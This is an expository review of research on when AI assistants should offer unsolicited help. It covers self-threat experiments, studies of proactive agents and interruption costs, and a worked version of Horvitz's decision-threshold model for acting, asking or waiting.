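People do seem to distinguish between a system that offers help and one that acts on its own when researchers ask what they would accept. Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, surveyed 305 people about 23 everyday situations. Respondents broadly accepted "soft paternalism", in which a system steers people but leaves the decision to them, and consistently resisted fully autonomous action. Yet they did not always think such action reduced their autonomy. They may have had other objections, such as the risk of mistakes, which a self-threat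 scale would not measure.

### When the AI is better at the job

Three earlier experiments by an overlapping group of researchers tested which kinds of AI help threaten people most. *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) studied 199 software developers. Unsolicited help raised self-threat and made the developers less willing to accept help, but only when the AI was more competent than they were.

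In *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (2024), Goutier, Diebel and colleagues reported an online experiment with 135 people. Unsolicited AI help increased self-threat more when the task was part of how people saw themselves. Nadler expected the same pattern when people help with matters central to a group's identity. If Nina takes pride in her presentations, she will probably mind a program's help with her slides more than its help with her expenses.

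Both results suggest that people compare themselves with machines. This wasn't obvious in advance, since the threat-to-self-esteem model holds that help hurts most when it comes from someone similar, and a program is not a peer. Few people feel inferior to a calculator, but writing good code or a persuasive presentation is still seen as a mark of skill. The exception for weaker AI also applies to fewer people as the technology improves. Adam and colleagues already described assistants that surpassed their users at many computational and repetitive tasks.

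Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024), in *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, measured how much people felt an AI reduced their confidence in their own competence. Ninety-two participants imagined writing code for a new feature and taking longer than usual. Either they asked an agent called CoCreator to take over, or it offered to without being asked. The loss of confidence averaged 3.45 out of 7 when they asked and 4.21 when they didn't (d ≈ 0.39). Satisfaction with the system averaged 4.23 when they asked and 3.14 when they didn't (d ≈ 0.60).

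The loss was greater for people who knew more about AI. At an average level of knowledge, volunteering help added about 0.8 points to the loss, and each further point on the seven-point knowledge scale added another 0.7. For someone one standard deviation below average, the estimated effect was roughly zero. People who follow AI closely may take its assessment of them more seriously, or may count dealing with it among their own skills. But ninety-two people are too few to estimate this pattern precisely.

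CoCreator was also an unusually overbearing assistant. It told users it had noticed they were slower than usual. In both versions, it took over the whole task and shared the code without letting users review it, so the experiment is better evidence about an agent that takes over someone's work than about one that suggests the next line of code.

A more recent experiment, *The New Social Image* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026), varied an AI's competence and initiative separately. Fifty people watched four videos of a team meeting in which an AI named TAI, a talking speaker in a decorated pot, sat in front of the team lead. TAI either waited until somebody said its name or often spoke up unprompted, and its suggestions were either good or poor. When the team discussed holiday plans, for example, the competent TAI proposed a shared calendar, while the incompetent one suggested that everybody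 email the lead.

Half the participants, who supervised people in their own jobs, answered as the team lead. They rated the lead's self-efficacy (belief in one's ability to do the job) on a seven-point scale.

| | TAI waits for its name | TAI speaks up unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| Good suggestions | 5.79 | 4.21 |

The lead's self-efficacy was highest when TAI was competent and waited. When TAI spoke up unprompted, self-efficacy fell by 1.58 points if its suggestions were good and by 0.68 if they were poor. The contrast was even sharper for autonomy, which on a five-point scale barely changed when an incompetent TAI interrupted (3.76 to 3.73) but dropped from 3.71 to 2.44 when a competent one did. A good suggestion settles the matter before the lead has said anything, whereas the lead can easily dismiss a bad one and still has to make the decision.

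The other participants answered as team members, and they rated the lead as less accountable when TAI was competent. Their accountability ratings averaged about 6 when TAI's suggestions were poor, whether or not it waited. When the suggestions were good, the ratings averaged 5.37 if TAI waited and 4.16 if it spoke up. These averages are rough because each group had only 25 people. TAI also spoke during a meeting in front of the lead's whole team, which is much more public than a message on Nina's screen.

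### Why a machine might threaten less, or more

The main reason to expect help from a machine to feel less threatening is that a machine doesn't think badly of anyone or expect favours. A person interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) said of asking people for help, "I feel embarrassed, like I owe them a favor", and did not feel this with AI. In three experiments on emotional support, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that people expected a human listener to be more judgmental than an AI (d = 0.71).

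People also put off asking other people for help when they need it. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues, 2025), 20 people assembled a model alongside a robot arm, and the researchers hid one of the pieces. Participants could get help from a remote human assistant by saying "need help". They took an average of 2.1 minutes to ask after realising they needed to, and two never asked. Afterwards, only six of the 20 were open to help from a human, while 11 were open to help from a robot, though the robot helper was hypothetical.

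Not everyone feels this relief from judgement. Shi and colleagues found that people who had chosen to talk to a human rated humans and AI as about equally non-judgmental. The researchers then randomly assigned people to a five-minute conversation with a human or an AI, regardless of their choice. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. An unsolicited assistant also reaches people who would not have chosen an AI, so studies of willing users probably overstate how welcome it is.

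Harari and Amir found more self-threat after requested help from ChatGPT than after requested help from Taylor, and still more when ChatGPT's help was unrequested. *Supporting Aging Well through Accessible Digital Games* (2025) quotes Fisher and colleagues, who argued in 1982 that requesting aid can threaten people because it involves "a public admission of inferiority". Typing a question to ChatGPT is private, so if fear of judgement were the only cause, requested help from an AI should be the least threatening kind.

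The researchers attribute the higher threat from requested AI help to the lack of reciprocity. This is plausible, but they did not measure whether participants thought about returning favours, so the experiment shows the difference but not that a lack of reciprocity caused it.

Another possibility is that people worry about what their colleagues will think. One of the five self-threat statements was that the participant would probably lose status for having used the helper's ideas. Someone who doesn't feel judged by ChatGPT could still agree with that statement because their office looks down on AI-written work. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) suggests that workers who need a colleague's help may feel uncomfortable admitting they have used AI, and may put extra effort into hiding it before they ask. The lower accountability ratings in the TAI experiment indicate that such worries have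 some basis.

Both arguments could be partly right. Suppose using AI at work adds 0.54 points to the score, the gap between the two kinds of requested help. If ChatGPT's unrequested message had otherwise hurt as much as Taylor's, it should have scored about 3.37 (2.83 + 0.54), but it scored 2.70. On this reading, people worry more about using AI in general but take its unrequested help less personally. Attribution theory offers a reason they would take it less personally. Taylor noticed this particular person and chose to spend time on them, while a pop-up may appear for everyone. An assistant that says it has noticed the user struggling, as CoCreator did, would lose that advantage. Nobody has tested this directly, but a test would need only one more version of Harari and Amir's message, with a reason that singles the user out.

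### What imagined help can't settle

In Harari and Amir's scenarios, the versions differed in more than who started the conversation. After a request, the helper said "Of course, I would be happy to help." When nobody had asked, it said "let me help you with this" and told the user to upload data, which sounds pushier. People who imagined asking for help had also decided they wanted it, while the others had given no sign of needing any. Some of the extra threat could therefore come from the tone or from the help being unwanted. Baker varied initiative and disempowerment separately for human help, but nobody has done the same for AI.

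Harari and Amir measured self-threat but did not manipulate it, so its link with turning help down may not be causal. Even if it is, self-threat explains only part of the reluctance. In the first experiment, each extra point of self-threat went with 0.42 points less willingness to accept help. ChatGPT's unsolicited message raised self-threat by 0.33 points, which would account for about 0.14 points of the 0.52-point drop in willingness, leaving roughly three-quarters to other causes. For PPointAI's offer, the same calculation attributes 0.22 points of a 0.50-point drop to self-threat. These estimates are rough, partly because the 0.42 comes from the human and AI versions combined, but they suggest that a designer who removed all belittlement would still face much of the resistance, perhaps because people were busy or saw no need for help.

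Participants also only reported what they would do, and they saw the assistant only once. By the tenth time a real assistant appears, users may have stopped attaching any meaning to its appearances or switched it off.

### People using real assistants

Studies with working systems are fewer, and most do not measure self-threat. In *Perceptions of the Helpfulness of Unexpected Agent Assistance* (2022), Candon, Hsu and colleagues had people play Space Invaders with a co-player that unexpectedly shot down enemies on their side of the screen, earning them points. The same program controlled the co-player every time, but the researchers told some players it was a human, some a computer and some an AI. Among the 186 people they analysed, the label made no significant difference to how helpful the co-player seemed, although people thought the "human" was warmer.

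Players also returned the favour. When the co-player came over early in the game, 69% of players later shot at least one of its enemies. Many did so because they had finished their own side, but 12 gave reciprocity as their reason, and seven of those 12 believed they were playing with an AI. Although the number is small, this is some evidence against the assumption that nobody feels indebted to a program. The game is a poor test of whether help wounds people's pride, however, because few people's professional reputations depend on how well they play Space Invaders.

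*When May I Help You?* (Vitry, Maeder and colleagues, 2026) compared requested and unsolicited help from a child-sized robot running on GPT-4o, which joined 28 pairs of people in an escape room. For half the pairs, the robot answered only when somebody used its name. For the others, it responded to everything it heard, and after 90 seconds of silence it asked how they were doing and whether it could help. The second group averaged 98 exchanges with the robot, compared with 29 in the first. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they liked the robot, how competent or warm they found it, or how much discomfort it caused them.

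The two groups did not differ significantly in performance either. Thirteen of the 14 pairs with the quieter robot solved the room, compared with 10 of the 14 with the talkative one. The researchers report a p value of .077 for this difference, close to the usual threshold of .05. That figure matches a calculation that treats all 56 people as independent, even though partners succeed or fail together. Counting pairs instead gives a p value of about .33, so chance alone would often produce a gap this large. The quieter robot also gave scheduled hints that nobody had asked for, so the experiment compared a little unsolicited help with a lot of it. The robot took part as a fellow player with extra knowledge of the room, and help from a fellow player may be less insulting than help from an assistant that steps into someone's own job.

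When people criticise real assistants, they talk more about interruption than about feeling incompetent. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), ten people played a game with an AI helper called PEARL, and four complained that it commented after each move. One objected that it "was telling me the answer before I asked it", and another that it gave feedback on unfinished changes. Several of the same players liked its explanations when they sought them out, so poor advice was not the main problem.

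*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) found that 16 people who used an assistant called SpotMe were mostly positive about it, and 15 of them rated how well its help fit what they were trying to do between 5 and 7 out of 7. But one felt "pressure" and "self-consciousness" when it responded to a thought they were still forming. This reaction is closer to what the self-threat scale is meant to measure, and it came from someone using a working program. Neither study can show how common such reactions are, or whether a person interrupting at the same moment would have caused more of them, because both had so few users and no human helper for comparison.

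Field deployments have recorded whether people accept unsolicited suggestions, but a refusal could mean that the user felt belittled or was just busy. The University of Göttingen's *DFG-Projekt Harmful Help from Information Systems* plans large field experiments with two companies to track acceptance, performance and satisfaction over a longer period.

Sarraf and Iden (2026), in *Agency Over Time*, have designed a four-week experiment on a business consulting task. Either the user or an AI writing assistant starts each exchange, and users have either a lot of control over the assistant's behavior or very little. They predict that people will feel more in charge, and value the AI's suggestions more, when they start the exchange themselves, and that being able to adjust the assistant will make its uninvited suggestions easier to accept. They have not reported any results. Four weeks should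 be long enough to see whether people get used to an assistant that starts the exchange, which a study using a single imagined message cannot show.

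## Deciding whether to help without being asked

The surest way for an assistant to avoid giving unwanted help is to wait for a request. If Tom had done that, Nina would have kept her slides. But he would also have left her alone on the day she was stuck on a chart and too embarrassed to say so. Waiting works well only if people ask whenever they want help, which they often don't do.

### What asking costs

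Morto-Corse and Carver published two experiments in 1980 on seeking and accepting help. They expected asking to be more unpleasant than accepting when people attributed their need to something about themselves, because asking would then mean admitting a shortcoming. In the first experiment, people sought less help when they had themselves to blame than when they could blame circumstances. In the second, people who had to seek help obtained less of it than people who could passively accept it. The predicted extra burden of asking for people who blamed themselves appeared only among those who were highly self-conscious by temperament.

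When people are offered help, they may accept some they don't want because refusing can seem rude. The second experiment therefore shows that people get less help when they have to ask for it, but it doesn't show that they wanted all the help they missed.

In Broll and colleagues' 1974 experiment with the logic problem, people liked the consultant less when they had requested the help, which also suggests that asking has a downside for the person who asks. Greenberg and Saxe found the opposite with their library-book story, but most requests to an AI assistant at work are probably more like the logic problem, because they concern something the user is supposed to be able to do.

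People also hesitate to ask for help because they expect to be a nuisance. Zhao and Epley, in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped* (2022), tested whether this expectation is accurate in six experiments with 2,118 people in the United States. In one, they offered visitors to a botanical garden a free instant photo if they asked a stranger to take it. Before asking, visitors predicted how the stranger would feel, and afterwards the stranger reported how it had felt, both on scales from 0 to 10.

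| | Visitors' prediction | Strangers' report |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to help | 7.45 | 8.87 |
| Good mood after helping | 6.80 | 7.87 |
| Inconvenience and annoyance | 3.21 | 0.51 |

The first stranger agreed in 46 of the 50 pairs. Visitors were often slow to ask and sounded apologetic, while the strangers tended to say yes at once and smile. About three-quarters of the visitors thought the stranger would help partly to avoid the discomfort of refusing, but only 2% of the strangers gave that as a motive.

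Taking a photo is a very small favour. When Zhao and Epley had people recall real requests from their own lives, the gap was smaller. People who had asked for help rated their helper's willingness at 7.80, and people who had been asked rated their own at 8.35. The experiments also can't show how many requests people never make, because the researchers told every visitor in the garden to ask. But visitors who expected more reluctance felt more anxious beforehand, so some people in their position would probably have gone without. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the work led Zhao to offer help unasked, and on a trip to Muir Woods she volunteered to take other visitors' photos.

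The worry about being a nuisance should matter much less with software, but the embarrassment that Morto-Corse and Carver studied may persist.

### Helpers hold back too

Would-be helpers also misjudge how the other person will react. In *Too Reluctant to Reach Out* (2022), Dungan, Munguia Gomez and Epley had 120 students send a supportive message to someone they knew at their university, and had 50 pairs of new acquaintances give and receive support face to face. In both cases the person offering support underestimated how well the other would receive it. A likely reason, according to the Association for Psychological Science's research summary *How Can I Help?*, is that people about to offer support worry mainly about whether they will do it competently, while recipients mainly notice warmth. *The surprise of reaching out* (2022) found that people also underestimated how much others appreciated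 smaller gestures, such as a short message to check in or a small gift.

Only 50 of the 120 students' messages got a reply, and people who disliked a message may have been less likely to answer. The face-to-face experiment doesn't have this problem, and its result was the same. A bigger limitation is that all of this support was emotional. A kind message doesn't imply that the recipient can't do her job, and she loses nothing if it is clumsy. Tom's rewrite implied that its recipient couldn't do hers, and she lost part of her weekend. The findings support sending a friend a message, but they only weakly support having a program edit someone's work unasked. They also depend on warmth, which users may not see in a program.

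### Users who do not know what to ask for

Companies now building personal AI assistants have a different reason for not waiting to be asked: many users don't know what to ask for. M.G. Siegler, an investor and blogger, calls this the "blank page" problem in *Profoundly Proactive* (2026). A user arrives with one idea, perhaps something a friend tried, and can't think of another once that is done. Being able to ask for anything makes this worse because the choice is overwhelming.

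The assistants that appeared or became more popular in the autumn of 2026 try to solve this by offering help before users ask. Meta's Muse has a feed of suggestions and nudges users directly. Instinct, a start-up's assistant that helped start the trend, messages new users to tell them what it can do. OpenAI has Dots, built into ChatGPT, and Anthropic has announced Duet. *The AI Assistant Wars* (Siegler, 2026) also lists Apple's Siri AI, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini Spark among Muse's rivals. With permission, such services go through a user's email, calendar and to-do list and decide what to bring up. Siegler describes getting a reminder to answer a message by its deadline, and old emails relevant to a question in a current thread, which would have taken many minutes to find by hand.

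This is a good argument for some unsolicited help. People can't ask for a reminder about a deadline they have forgotten, or for a feature they don't know exists. The argument is much weaker for tasks the user is already doing. On Friday evening, for example, Nina already had a deck and a plan for it.

There is little evidence that people like being nudged. Muse was still the most popular app in Apple's App Store six weeks after its launch, but a ranking of downloads doesn't show how many users welcomed the nudges or switched them off. The ranking may also reflect Meta's ability to promote an app to billions of people. Siegler is an enthusiast who tests these products for a living, and even he warns that too many nudges, or ones that reveal too much about what the service knows, could drive people away. Companies such as Meta also benefit when a nudge brings somebody back to the app, even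 if it is no use to that person.

### Who welcomes unrequested help

Designers might hope to predict who likes unsolicited help, and culture is the best-studied candidate for a predictor. Mojaverian and Kim's *Interpreting a Helping Hand* (2013) found that Asian Americans did better with unsolicited support than with support they had asked for, while European Americans showed little difference. In the first experiment, people worked on a stressful task beside the researchers' accomplice, who posed as another participant studying mathematics. They either had the chance to ask the accomplice for help or were helped before they could ask. In the second, people imagined situations such as struggling to pay their bills and getting advice from a sister, with or without asking her. Mojaverian and Kim think that unsolicited help is a sign of care, that asking risks burdening a relationship, and that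 Asian Americans give both more weight.

If they are right, the result may not carry over to software, because a program's help is poor evidence that anybody cares, and asking a program burdens no one.

The result doesn't hold up well across studies of people either. For *Social Support in Two Cultures*, Morling, Uchida and Frentrup asked 52 students in the United States and 52 in Japan to describe recent occasions when somebody had done something for them. They expected European Americans to prefer requested help and Japanese students to prefer unrequested help, but found the reverse. European Americans reported more positive emotions and more control when they hadn't asked for the help, while Japanese students felt more competent, autonomous and connected when they had.

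How much students needed help explained part of the Japanese result. Both groups needed help more when they asked for it, but the difference was 1.32 points on a five-point scale for the Japanese students and 0.49 for the Americans. When the researchers took need into account, much of the cultural difference in autonomy and connection disappeared. One Japanese student was working out how to use an unfamiliar laboratory machine when a graduate student stepped in to demonstrate. The first student thought trial and error would have worked eventually, and called the help "a bit appreciated but also a bit of a hindrance."

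Cultures also differ in whether people give help unasked. In *Solicitation matters*, Hashimoto, Ohashi and Yamaguchi (2022) asked 118 Japanese and 52 European American students whether they would support someone close to them who was under great stress. If the person had not asked for help, 33% of the Japanese students said they would, compared with 88.5% of the Americans. If the person had asked, nearly everyone in both groups said they would. The Japanese students were also more inclined to think it better not to help without an explicit request. The researchers suggest that the person in trouble doesn't ask and the friend doesn't offer because both fear rejection. An assistant that waited to be asked would leave such a person without help, but stepping in might well embarrass them.

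These studies give designers no good reason to set an assistant's behaviour by nationality or ethnic group, because the two research teams got opposite results with similar groups of students. How much a person needs the help and what kind of help it is seem more useful to consider.

Naqvi and colleagues interviewed 32 people with type 2 diabetes, who generally welcomed unrequested encouragement from their families but were divided about unrequested information and practical help. Some were glad of any news about diabetes, while others didn't want to hear it. They mostly disliked being told what to do, even when they admitted that it worked. One man said he sometimes hadn't liked his wife's instructions, but he still had his feet, hands and sight.

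The people interviewed were surprisingly relaxed about relatives doing things for them that they could have done themselves. Researchers had classed this as "overprotective" support, and the threat-to-self-esteem model gives good reason to expect resentment. But one man whose wife prepared his medication explained that the couple had divided up the jobs, and this was one of hers. Help that follows an agreed division of work may not imply anything about the recipient's ability. Tom and Nina had no such agreement. However, everyone interviewed had at least one supportive relative, so the study leaves out people whose families had driven them away with advice.

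Even people who seriously need help can find it distressing. Newsom and Schulz (1998), in *Caregiving from the recipient's perspective*, studied 276 physically disabled people, on average 77 years old, whose spouses helped them. Nearly 40% reported some emotional distress over the help they got. People with lower self-esteem reported more distress, and distress predicted depression up to a year later. A review, *Another Side to Caregiving*, reports that as many as two-thirds of physically impaired older adults who get help with daily activities react badly to some of it.

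These figures cover all help, requested or not, and low self-esteem could cause both the distress and the later depression. Few of these people would have been better off without help in dressing or climbing the stairs, but the figures show that necessary, correct help can still hurt. Imposed help was merely neutral for the office workers in Deelstra and colleagues' study, even when they couldn't solve the problem alone, which may be a milder case of the same thing. A rule for deciding when to help therefore has to account for the harm that help can do even when it is right.

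### A threshold for acting

The standard way to set such a rule comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), which discusses software in which either the user or the program can take the first step. Mutlu calls it "the foundational framework" in a university lecture on the timing of proactive systems. Horvitz had built LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program Outlook. When somebody opened a message, LookOut used the message's wording to estimate the probability that they would want to check their calendar or schedule a meeting. It had been trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and drafted an appointment.

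Horvitz's method starts from four possible outcomes. The user either wants the help or doesn't, and the assistant either acts or waits. Each outcome has a value to the user. Only two differences between those values affect the decision:

- B is the gain from acting, compared with waiting, when the user wants the help.
- C is the cost of acting, compared with waiting, when the user does not want it.

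If p is the probability that the user wants the help, acting brings an average gain of p × B and an average cost of (1 − p) × C. The assistant should act when the gain is larger:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + B).

Suppose that a good draft appointment gives the user 6 points of benefit and an unwanted one does 2 points of harm. The threshold is 2 / (2 + 6) = 0.25, so the assistant should act if there is more than a one-in-four chance that the user wants the help. It could be wrong almost three times out of four and still do more good than harm on average, because each success does three times as much good as each failure does harm. The scale is arbitrary, and multiplying both values by ten would leave the threshold unchanged.

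Horvitz's formula has no separate term for the sting of being helped. Let t be the self-threat that unsolicited help causes whether or not the person wanted it. The assistant should now act only when

p × B − (1 − p) × C − t > 0, or p > (C + t) / (C + B).

With t = 2, the threshold doubles to (2 + 2) / (2 + 6) = 0.5. If t is as large as B, the threshold reaches 1 and the assistant should never act, however sure it is. C must cover only the other trouble that unwanted help causes, such as having to close a window or restore a file, because including hurt feelings in C would count them twice.

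B depends on what would have happened if the assistant had waited. If the user would have asked a moment later, acting first saves her only the trouble of asking. Suppose the help is worth 10 points and the effort and embarrassment of asking take away 2. If she would have asked with probability q, waiting would have given her q × (10 − 2) points on average, so B = 10 − 8q. With C and t both still 2, the thresholds are as follows.

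| If the assistant waits, the user… | B | Threshold without self-threat | Threshold with self-threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| will very probably ask (q = 0.9) | 2.8 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| may or may not ask (q = 0.5) | 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| will never ask (q = 0) | 10 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The product makers' argument applies to the bottom row, where the user has forgotten a deadline or doesn't know that the assistant can help. A programmer who uses an AI all day and readily asks it for things is in the top row, and an assistant should rarely step in before she asks. The colleague who is too embarrassed to ask is also in the bottom row, but her t may be well above 2, since the same embarrassment could make an offer of help hurt.

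### Asking first

LookOut could also ask the user whether she wanted help. Horvitz points out that asking is usually better than acting when the user doesn't want the help, and worse when she does, because she has to answer before she gets it. This produces two thresholds for p. The assistant should wait below the lower one, ask between them, and act above the higher one.

Let k be the cost of reading and answering the question. A user who wants the help says yes and gets B. A user who doesn't says no and avoids C. What happens to t is less obvious. It would be natural to assume that an offer hurts less than finished work, but Harari and Amir found no significant difference between the two in self-threat, so the example charges t for both. The average value of asking is then p × B − k − t, which leads to two conditions:

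- Asking beats waiting when p > (k + t) / B.
- Acting beats asking when (1 − p) × C < k, or p > 1 − k / C.

The second condition says that an assistant should skip the question only when the expected cost of a wrong guess is lower than the cost of asking. With B = 6, C = 2, t = 2 and k = 0.5, the thresholds are about 0.42 and 0.75. Waiting always scores 0, and the other two options compare with it like this:

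| Chance that the user wants help | Acting | Asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.6 | −0.7 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | Act |

The result depends heavily on the assumption about t. If asking carried only half the self-threat of acting, it would become worthwhile at a 0.25 probability that the user wants help, and acting would never be the best choice in this example, even if the user certainly wanted help.

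The calculation also assumes that people answer truthfully and that saying no is no harder than saying yes. People accept some offers out of politeness, though probably fewer from a program. Horvitz tried to make refusing easy. When the user said "not now" or "go away", LookOut's animated character nodded and disappeared. If the user ignored it, it waited for a while, made an apologetic gesture and left. It stayed longer when she was more likely to want help, or when it detected her saying "hmm".

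### Putting numbers on the rule

A program that estimates from a user's behaviour how likely she is to want help may learn only what she wants to get done. LookOut kept learning from its users by storing a message as relevant to scheduling if they opened the calendar within a set time after reading it. Opening the calendar shows that the user wanted to schedule something, but not that she wanted a program to do it for her. Similarly, Tom was right that Nina wanted a finished deck by Monday but wrong that she wanted him to finish it.

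Whether an assistant should act can depend on whether it estimates the chance that a user has a goal or the chance that they want help with it. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that a user is trying to write a summary, and that 40% of people writing a summary would like help with it. The chance that this user wants help is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. An assistant that offers help only when this chance is above 0.5 should not offer it here. If it used the 0.9 instead, it would offer help, and nearly two out of three such offers would be unwanted.

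The value of help is hard to measure because it includes later effects. Mojaverian (2014), in *Helping to Inspire*, had students work on a task in which they either could ask for assistance or got it without asking, and then gave them a second, related task. Students who had been able to ask did the most creative and complex work on the second task. This was true of both Asian Americans and European Americans, even though Asian Americans in a companion study had judged unsolicited assistance more favourably. A designer who estimated the value of the help from how much people liked it would have misjudged it for Asian Americans. The benefit may have come from being able to choose whether to ask, and not from the assistance itself.

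Horvitz notes that unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else and less when she has a bigger screen, because an unnecessary window then covers less of her work. Unwanted help may also make her treat the helper worse. Greenberg and Saxe asked their students how much time they would later spend helping the classmate with the library book, on a scale from 1 (less than an hour) to 10 (more than eight hours).

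| | Book was useful | Book was useless, and lending it cost the classmate time |
|---|---|---|
| Student requested it | 3.28 | 2.88 |
| Classmate offered it | 4.00 | 2.32 |
| Classmate imposed it | 4.44 | 2.39 |

When the students had asked for the book, they gave the classmate about the same credit whether or not it was useful, but when they hadn't asked, they gave much less credit for a useless one. The pattern fell just short of statistical significance, and the favours were imagined ones between students. Still, it makes sense that people who ask for help accept part of the responsibility if it fails. An assistant that helps without being asked would have to be right more often to keep the same goodwill.

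Self-threat (t) is the hardest term to include, because nobody knows how many minutes of saved work make up for one point of it on a rating scale. It also varies between people and tasks. The software developers in Adam and colleagues' study felt it only when the AI was more competent than they were, so t may rise along with B as assistants improve.

Horvitz's solution was to let users set the values or, much more easily, choose the two thresholds. A user's choice of threshold implies how they weigh the costs against the gains. If self-threat is left out, someone who wants the assistant to act only when it is at least 80% sure is behaving as if unwanted help were four times as bad as wanted help is good. Most people never change a default setting, though, so the designer's estimate still matters, and it should include only the user's gains and costs. A company that includes its own gain from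 renewed use in B will set the threshold too low for the user.

### Urgent and irreversible harm

When a user is in a hurry, she loses more if the assistant does nothing, so B rises and the threshold falls. Suppose that a user is about to miss a flight she has forgotten, and that telling her the quickest way to the airport is worth 60 points instead of 6. With C and t still 2, the assistant should act if the chance that she wants this help exceeds 4 / 62, or about 6%. If the delay from asking first wasted half the benefit, asking would not be the best choice at any probability. Self-threat hardly matters at these stakes because, even if the reminder made her feel foolish, she would feel worse if she missed the flight.

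Irreversible actions raise the threshold. The user can close an unwanted calendar window, but nobody can take back an unfinished contract that the assistant has sent to a client. Suppose that this mistake loses 200 points and the other values are the same as in the first example. The assistant should then send the contract without asking only if the probability that the user wants it sent is above 1 − 0.5 / 200, or 99.75%.

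No assistant should rely on such a precise estimate. To be 95% confident that the assistant was wrong less than 0.25% of the time, a developer would need about 1,200 test cases like this one without a single error, and LookOut's entire training set was smaller than that. An assistant should get the user's approval before taking an irreversible action, even when its confidence meets the formula's threshold for going ahead.

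Some cases are both urgent and irreversible. Nina presses "send", and the assistant detects that the attachment contains another client's prices. There may be no time to ask her about it, and if the assistant cancels the email, the client may miss a deadline. But it can hold the email for half a minute and tell her why. This gives her time to stop a mistake she could not have undone. If the assistant is wrong, she can send the email at once and loses only a few seconds, so C is small again.

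## Choosing when to step in

Most help is less urgent than stopping a price list from going to the wrong person. Suppose Nina is writing her sixth slide when an assistant notices that a sales figure on the second is out of date. It could tell her immediately, when she finishes the slide, or just before she sends the deck. The correction is about as useful to her at any of these times, but if the assistant tells her immediately, she may lose track of what she was about to write.

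### What an interruption costs

An interruption of a few seconds can make somebody lose their place. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had 300 students repeat a sequence of seven steps, each a simple choice such as whether a character was red or yellow. The students knew the order because the steps' initials spelled "unravel". Every six steps or so, they had to type a few characters into a box before carrying on. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which they went on to the wrong step, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. The students still chose as accurately as before within each step, so the errors came from forgetting where they were in the sequence, not from general carelessness.

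People also need time to get back into a task. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people a series of short computer tasks, such as adding four numbers or answering questions about a passage. For two of every three tasks, a window covered the screen with a news summary to read or a decision about shares to make. Half the participants got the window midway through a task, and the other half just after finishing one. Everybody had the same amount to do, so only the timing differed.

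Participants who got the window midway through a task took 3% to 27% longer on interrupted tasks than on similar uninterrupted ones, depending on the kind of task. This excludes time spent on the window itself. The average delay was only three or four seconds, on tasks that otherwise took 29 seconds. Participants who got the window between tasks did not slow down measurably. Total working time didn't differ reliably between the two groups, probably because some people work faster than others.

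The groups differed more clearly in mood and accuracy. On a scale from 1 (not annoying) to 25 (intolerable), participants rated interruptions midway through a task at 11.4 and interruptions between tasks at 7.3. Those who got the window midway also made twice as many errors, about 22 per 100 tasks compared with 11. They made as many errors on tasks without an interruption as on interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that these participants were holding back some attention for the next window. If so, an assistant that might interrupt at any moment does some harm even when it doesn't interrupt, and users would benefit from knowing when to expect interruptions.

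Interruptions disrupt people less between tasks than during them, likely for two reasons. First, someone interrupted halfway through a sum has to rebuild the running total afterwards, but once she has typed in the answer, she no longer needs the total. Second, people can find their place more easily after a break between tasks. Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Opportune moments for task interruptions* that people remember a long procedure as a few groups of steps. After a break between groups, they only have to recall which group comes next, without also working out how far they had got within one.

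To test this, they had 48 students make six quick decisions in a fixed order, which the students were likely to remember as two groups of three. An interruption inside a group, just before the third decision, delayed the students by 639 milliseconds when they resumed, compared with 515 for one between the groups. But an interruption before the second decision, also inside a group, delayed them by only 485, perhaps because someone who has just started has little to lose track of. Hirsch and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which better-timed interruptions left people less annoyed and frustrated but did not help them resume faster.

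The delays in these experiments are short because the tasks were small. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) cites research in which software developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes when working on a program's architecture or security. A suggestion that saves two minutes is worth a four-second delay, but not a ten-minute one. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* notes that people often forget to return to the interrupted task at all.

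### Offers during real programming work

Programmers have a natural break when they finish a unit of code and "commit" it, which saves it to the project's history. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) looked at whether this is a good moment for unsolicited help. JetBrains, a software company that employs two of the researchers, added a feature called ProAIDE to one of its code editors, and 15 professional developers used it for five days of their normal work. ProAIDE offered advice on code quality after a developer committed code, gave the AI an ambiguous instruction, or declined an edit the AI had proposed. The developer could open the advice, dismiss the offer or ignore it.

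ProAIDE made 229 offers. Developers opened 52% of the 155 that followed a commit, 46% of the 35 that followed an ambiguous instruction, and 31% of the 39 that followed a declined edit. They dismissed 62% of that last group, which one developer said felt "like advertisement".

If every offer is treated as independent, the 21-point gap between commits and declined edits has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 38 points. The real uncertainty is greater because the same few developers received all the offers. The six-point gap between commits and ambiguous instructions could easily be due to chance. Developers who had just given the AI an instruction were in the middle of a task, but they were already dealing with the AI and wanted something from it, which may matter as much as being at a natural break.

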